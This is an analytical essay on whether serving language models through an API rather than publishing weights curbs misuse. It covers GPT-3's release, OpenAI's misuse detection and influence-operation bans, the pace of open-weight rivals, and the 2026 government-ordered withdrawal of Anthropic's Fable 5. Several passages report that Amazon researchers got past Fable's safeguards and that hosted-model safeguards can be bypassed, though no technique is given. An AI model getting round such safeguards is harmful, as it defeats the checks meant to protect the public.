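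Preventing misuse has become a weak reason for OpenAI to withhold the original GPT-3, a retired model that no longer brings in revenue and that other developers' open models matched long ago. OpenAI released GPT-2 in full after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, but it has not done the same with GPT-3. Publishing it now would let researchers repeat the old experiments at little added risk. OpenAI may have other reasons to hold back, such as trade secrets or copyrighted training text.

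Several safety researchers left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic, and outsiders often cited the API as an example of the commercial pressure they believed had driven the researchers out. Shevlane notes that the researchers had not publicly criticised OpenAI, so this remained a guess about their motives.

### The paper and the publicity

Leahy believed that the GPT-3 paper did nearly all the damage. If he was right, OpenAI restricted the wrong thing when it limited access to the model but published the paper. He told Shevlane that before GPT-3, most researchers thought simply making models bigger was silly, and that this had usefully slowed progress towards dangerous systems. He called OpenAI's decision to publish that paper, and others measuring the gains from scale, "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever".

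EleutherAI concluded that restricting the model was close to "security theatre". It expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought nothing could keep well-funded actors from building their own models. Neither OpenAI nor EleutherAI had measured how harm was distributed among actors. As evidence that others were catching up, EleutherAI named six large models, but two of them, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, came out before the GPT-3 paper. Those two support the claim that other laboratories would have scaled up anyway, which makes the GPT-3 paper look less decisive than Leahy believed.

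OpenAI's researchers had worried about this too. One told Shevlane that they delayed the paper, though only by months, and then released "just a really big, dull paper" full of graphs and analysis. They gave little prominence to examples of the model's writing, and OpenAI published no blog post about the paper.

The API undid this effort. Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 to 25 July 2020, nearly two months after the paper appeared, as early users shared their results online. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from the middle of that month and found that mentions rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours. The most popular showed GPT-3 writing working code. A product needs publicity, so the API's commercial purpose conflicted directly with one of the researchers' safety aims.

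The defence of the API is that it guards against misuse by spammers and harassers. Most of them can't spend millions of dollars training a large model, as a government or a rival laboratory still could, and OpenAI can refuse them access to its own. Publishing the weights would not have avoided the publicity, since people would have posted the same demonstrations. Leahy's worry about scaling is an argument for keeping both the paper and the model secret. EleutherAI favoured openness because it believed it was already too late for secrecy.

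## The evidence on misuse, copying and withdrawal of access

The case for an API depends on four conditions: the provider recognises misuse, abusers have no equivalent model to download, the provider is willing to cut off access, and the provider shares what it learns. More than six years after the launch, there is evidence on all four, though much of it comes from providers.

### What a provider can see

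In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, started a blog under a fake name and filled it with text from GPT-3. He didn't have access to the model, so he asked a doctoral student who did to run a script for him. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* that a self-help post about overthinking reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. Few readers suspected that a machine had written it, and Porr revealed the experiment himself. A classifier run on his posts would have found only bland advice, because the deception was in the byline, which OpenAI could not see.

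By contrast, the sexual stories about children that OpenAI found in AI Dungeon in April 2021 were objectionable regardless of who wrote them or where they went, so software could identify them from the text. But the filter that the game's makers added also caught innocent stories. Players complained that it flagged a mention of an eight-year-old laptop.

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews OpenAI's first two years of running the API. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, a count that excludes any it failed to detect. The misuse was often not the kind it had prepared for. It had built its rules and detection around political disinformation and malware, then found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of outputs because it expected propagandists to want long articles.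 A pilot study found that the caps had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater risk. These findings support OpenAI's premise that nobody can predict how people will use a general model. They also show OpenAI correcting its mistakes, which it could not have done for a published model.

The volume of text makes abuse harder to catch. GPT-3 was generating 4.5 billion words a day in March 2021, or about 9 million outputs if each runs to 500 words. Suppose, using invented rates, that one output in 10,000 is abusive, and that a filter catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of harmless outputs. Each day it would catch 810 abusive outputs and raise about 90,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Staff who spent a minute on each flag would need about 1,500 hours a day. OpenAI said in *GPT‑3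 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) that it had set its own filter to err on the side of caution and accepted more false positives as a result. A provider can do better by looking for patterns across an account, since spammers usually send more than one message.

One might hope to catch a propaganda campaign from patterns across accounts, and on 8 October 2026 OpenAI described two such campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian one ran a sham research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators hid their location because OpenAI does not serve Russia. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that they used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks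 and official denials. The Iranian campaign placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven fake journalists. The articles dated from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign had been publishing for more than a year when OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts involved.

OpenAI rated the Russian campaign five on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. It had never before disrupted one at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In one case the operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, but warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing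 to do with.

OpenAI mostly saw these operators writing reports to a superior rather than producing propaganda. Employees in Latin America, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, did much of the centre's research. Banning the accounts took away a useful office tool, but the campaign could probably have continued without it. Still, the reports let OpenAI see the whole operation, which it would never have seen if the Russians had been running a downloaded model.

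Users can also sometimes get round the safeguards on hosted models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic suspected that no provider could yet prevent this completely.

None of these cases shows how much misuse goes unnoticed, but a blind trial could. With the company's permission, outside testers would set up sham spam and propaganda accounts without its monitoring staff knowing which they were. The testers would then record how many of these accounts the staff caught, how long it took, and how many ordinary customers were flagged.

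### Open alternatives

OpenAI's staff had expected their lead over other developers to last a year at most. It lasted about two years, judging by when others published a model as good as GPT-3.

| Model | Weights released | Parameters | Performance against the largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (EleutherAI) | June 2021 | 6 billion | Well below |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | February 2022 | 20 billion | Below |
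| OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022, to approved researchers | 175 billion | About equal |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | 176 billion | Same size, somewhat weaker in English |

Meta's researchers reported that OPT-175B was comparable to GPT-3. Stanford's HELM project, which ran 30 models through the same tests later that year, found that the two performed similarly and that BLOOM did worse. But Meta gave OPT's weights only to researchers who applied for them, so the one model that had clearly caught up with GPT-3 was not available to everyone. In early 2023, Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version of its LLaMA model beat GPT-3 on most tests. This version could run on a single graphics processor, whereas a model the size of GPT-3 needed several. Within about a week of the announcement, someone leaked the weights, which made them available to anyone, but by then OpenAI was about to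 release GPT-4.

Would the copies have come sooner if OpenAI had published more? Ben Cottier, a researcher who studied how models like GPT-3 spread, tried to put numbers on this in 2022:

- If OpenAI had published its training code, GPT-NeoX-20B would have arrived about two months earlier (he was 90% confident of one to six months) and OPT-175B about two weeks earlier (one to six weeks).
- Disclosing all the hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, saves a later developer about 8% of the computing cost. For GPT-3 that was roughly $440,000. OpenAI did disclose them, and EleutherAI based its own settings on them.
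- Publishing the weights would have done little to speed up the leading laboratories, because they were short of computing power and skilled staff rather than finished models to look at.

These estimates are one person's judgements, with wide ranges, and they concern how fast developers could build models. Somebody who only wanted to use GPT-3 to write spam did not need to build one, and publishing the weights would have removed a wait of two years or more for that person, provided they could find the hardware. Cottier's figures support Leahy's complaint that OpenAI revealed a lot in its paper, but they do not show that keeping the weights private was pointless.

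The wait has since become much shorter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That average can hide a larger gap in a particular skill, and a misuser needs only one skill. In June 2026 Anthropic tested whether other models could find the software flaws that its new model Fable 5 had found in a disputed demonstration. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several could, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic also maintained that Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. If both claims are right, withholding Fable did not stop people from finding those particular flaws, but withholding Mythos still denied attackers a level of skill that no model they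 could download had.

In August 2025 OpenAI returned to publishing weights with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It said they would help developers who wanted to run and adapt a model on their own machines, and smaller organisations that could not afford hosted models or needed more flexibility. Altman also wanted the world to build on open models made in the United States. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger model for biology and hacking, as an attacker might. They concluded that even this version did not reach the company's threshold for high capability and added little to what existing open models could do.

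This argument differed from the one in the 2020 launch post, which testing could not have settled. In 2025 OpenAI chose the harms that worried it most, measured a bad case and accepted the remaining risk.

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that publishing their weights would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than serving them behind good safeguards. Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. He put the deaths from COVID at about 30 million and the added chance of such a pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". A chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires a chance nearer 0.3%, or some chance of deadlier pandemics.

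Even so, Greenblatt thought the benefits probably outweighed the deaths. Open weights let people outside the companies do safety research and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so he valued even a small reduction in that risk highly. He did not advocate such releases, which he called "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, but he thought people worried about takeover should not campaign against them either. His view would be different for models that could substantially speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help. The case for open weights would also weaken if companies gave outside researchers better access, which is another reason for the research API that Bucknall and Trager proposed.

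A commenter objected that safety researchers had mostly used small open models and hardly used the largest ones. If so, a developer could publish its small models, withhold its large ones and lose little of the benefit. Greenblatt agreed that the size of the benefit was quite uncertain. His estimate of the deaths is also uncertain, since it depends on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent.

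Testing whether API controls still matter for a given danger would require fine-tuning the best downloadable model for the relevant task and comparing it with the hosted one. It would also help to know what people do after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives some evidence. It describes a probably Russian operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

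### The withdrawal of Fable in June 2026

OpenAI loses almost nothing from most of the bans it publicises. For example, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ban on a scam network that posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia, and no company would want to keep such a customer. Withdrawing a popular model is much harder, because honest customers lose access too. Anthropic had to do this on government orders within days of a launch.

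Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

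On 12 June the government told Anthropic to take both models down. The two sides disagree about what happened. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to comply and no details of the threat. An official said that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, as Fortune (2026) reported.

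The Commerce Department issued the formal decision in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut out everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Its older models stayed online (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

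Officials cited national security, fearing that hostile users could reach Mythos's hacking abilities through Fable. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, exposed only minor flaws that were already known, and got Fable to do nothing that weaker models could not. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

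In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision. The official account is harder to accept if, as Anthropic says, researchers from that centre tested both the original and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

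Anthropic and the Pentagon had also fallen out over military use of Anthropic's models, and officials had learned that the company was giving Mythos to about 50 more organisations than the government had approved. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Amazon's discovery may have triggered the order without being the only reason for it.

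On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a group of US organisations. The group was made up of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release.

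Customers lost access to Fable for about 18 days. Organisations using Mythos to fix their software lost access until at least 26 June, and some foreign ones waited longer. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The episode shows that a provider can withdraw a hosted model from hundreds of millions of people in an evening, which would be impossible with published weights. It also supports Shevlane's point that an API gives governments a way to control access, though he had imagined them using laws rather than a private letter. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress had not written export controls for models accessed through an API.

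This case is weaker evidence about whether a provider will act without being ordered to. If the government was right about the danger, then Anthropic, which had just filed to sell shares to the public, kept a dangerous product on sale until it received an order. If Anthropic was right, there was little danger, and access was withdrawn when it should not have been. The technical evidence favours Anthropic, although Anthropic supplied most of it.

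A better test would be a case in which a provider restricts a profitable model or a large customer without being ordered to, under rules it had already published. Anthropic has begun drafting such rules with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The rules would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says it will start countermeasures for the most severe cases as soon as it confirms the severity.

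### What OpenAI has shared

In 2020 OpenAI promised in general terms to share its lessons, and its March 2022 review was a real attempt to do so. OpenAI admitted that its output limits had achieved little and that it had been slow to act on some misuse because it had no clear policy. It also admitted that it had filtered toxic text from GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it thought of the model as an internal research project. OpenAI said it was "actively exploring" ways to publish statistics on safety incidents that year.

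The later evidence is mostly case studies. OpenAI has published threat reports since early 2024, and by October 2026 it had exposed 30 covert influence operations. The reports can be detailed. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is mostly about accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI has also described Chinese accounts that generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Other companies can learn from the reports. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), for instance, OpenAI warned that a single operation may spread its work over several platforms and AI models, so that no one provider sees all of it.

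But a company chooses its own case studies, and readers cannot work out a rate from them. Thirty operations in two and a half years might be nearly all that took place or a small fraction.

OpenAI has shown that it can estimate and publish how often people use ChatGPT in particular ways. In September 2025 its researchers and outside economists released *How People Use ChatGPT*, which used automated classifiers to sort more than a million conversations by purpose without anyone reading them. The study covers writing, tutoring, advice and other uses, but was not designed to measure abuse. A month later the company estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. It could presumably produce a similar estimate for fraud or harassment, at least for the cases its classifiers detect.

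If OpenAI regularly published how many accounts it closed and why, how long each had been active, how many customers appealed and how many of those turned out to be innocent, that would largely meet the fourth condition. An outside auditor would need to check a sample. Other developers could also use the figures to judge which safeguards are worth copying. They can already tell from the 2022 review that a cap on output length isn't worth copying.
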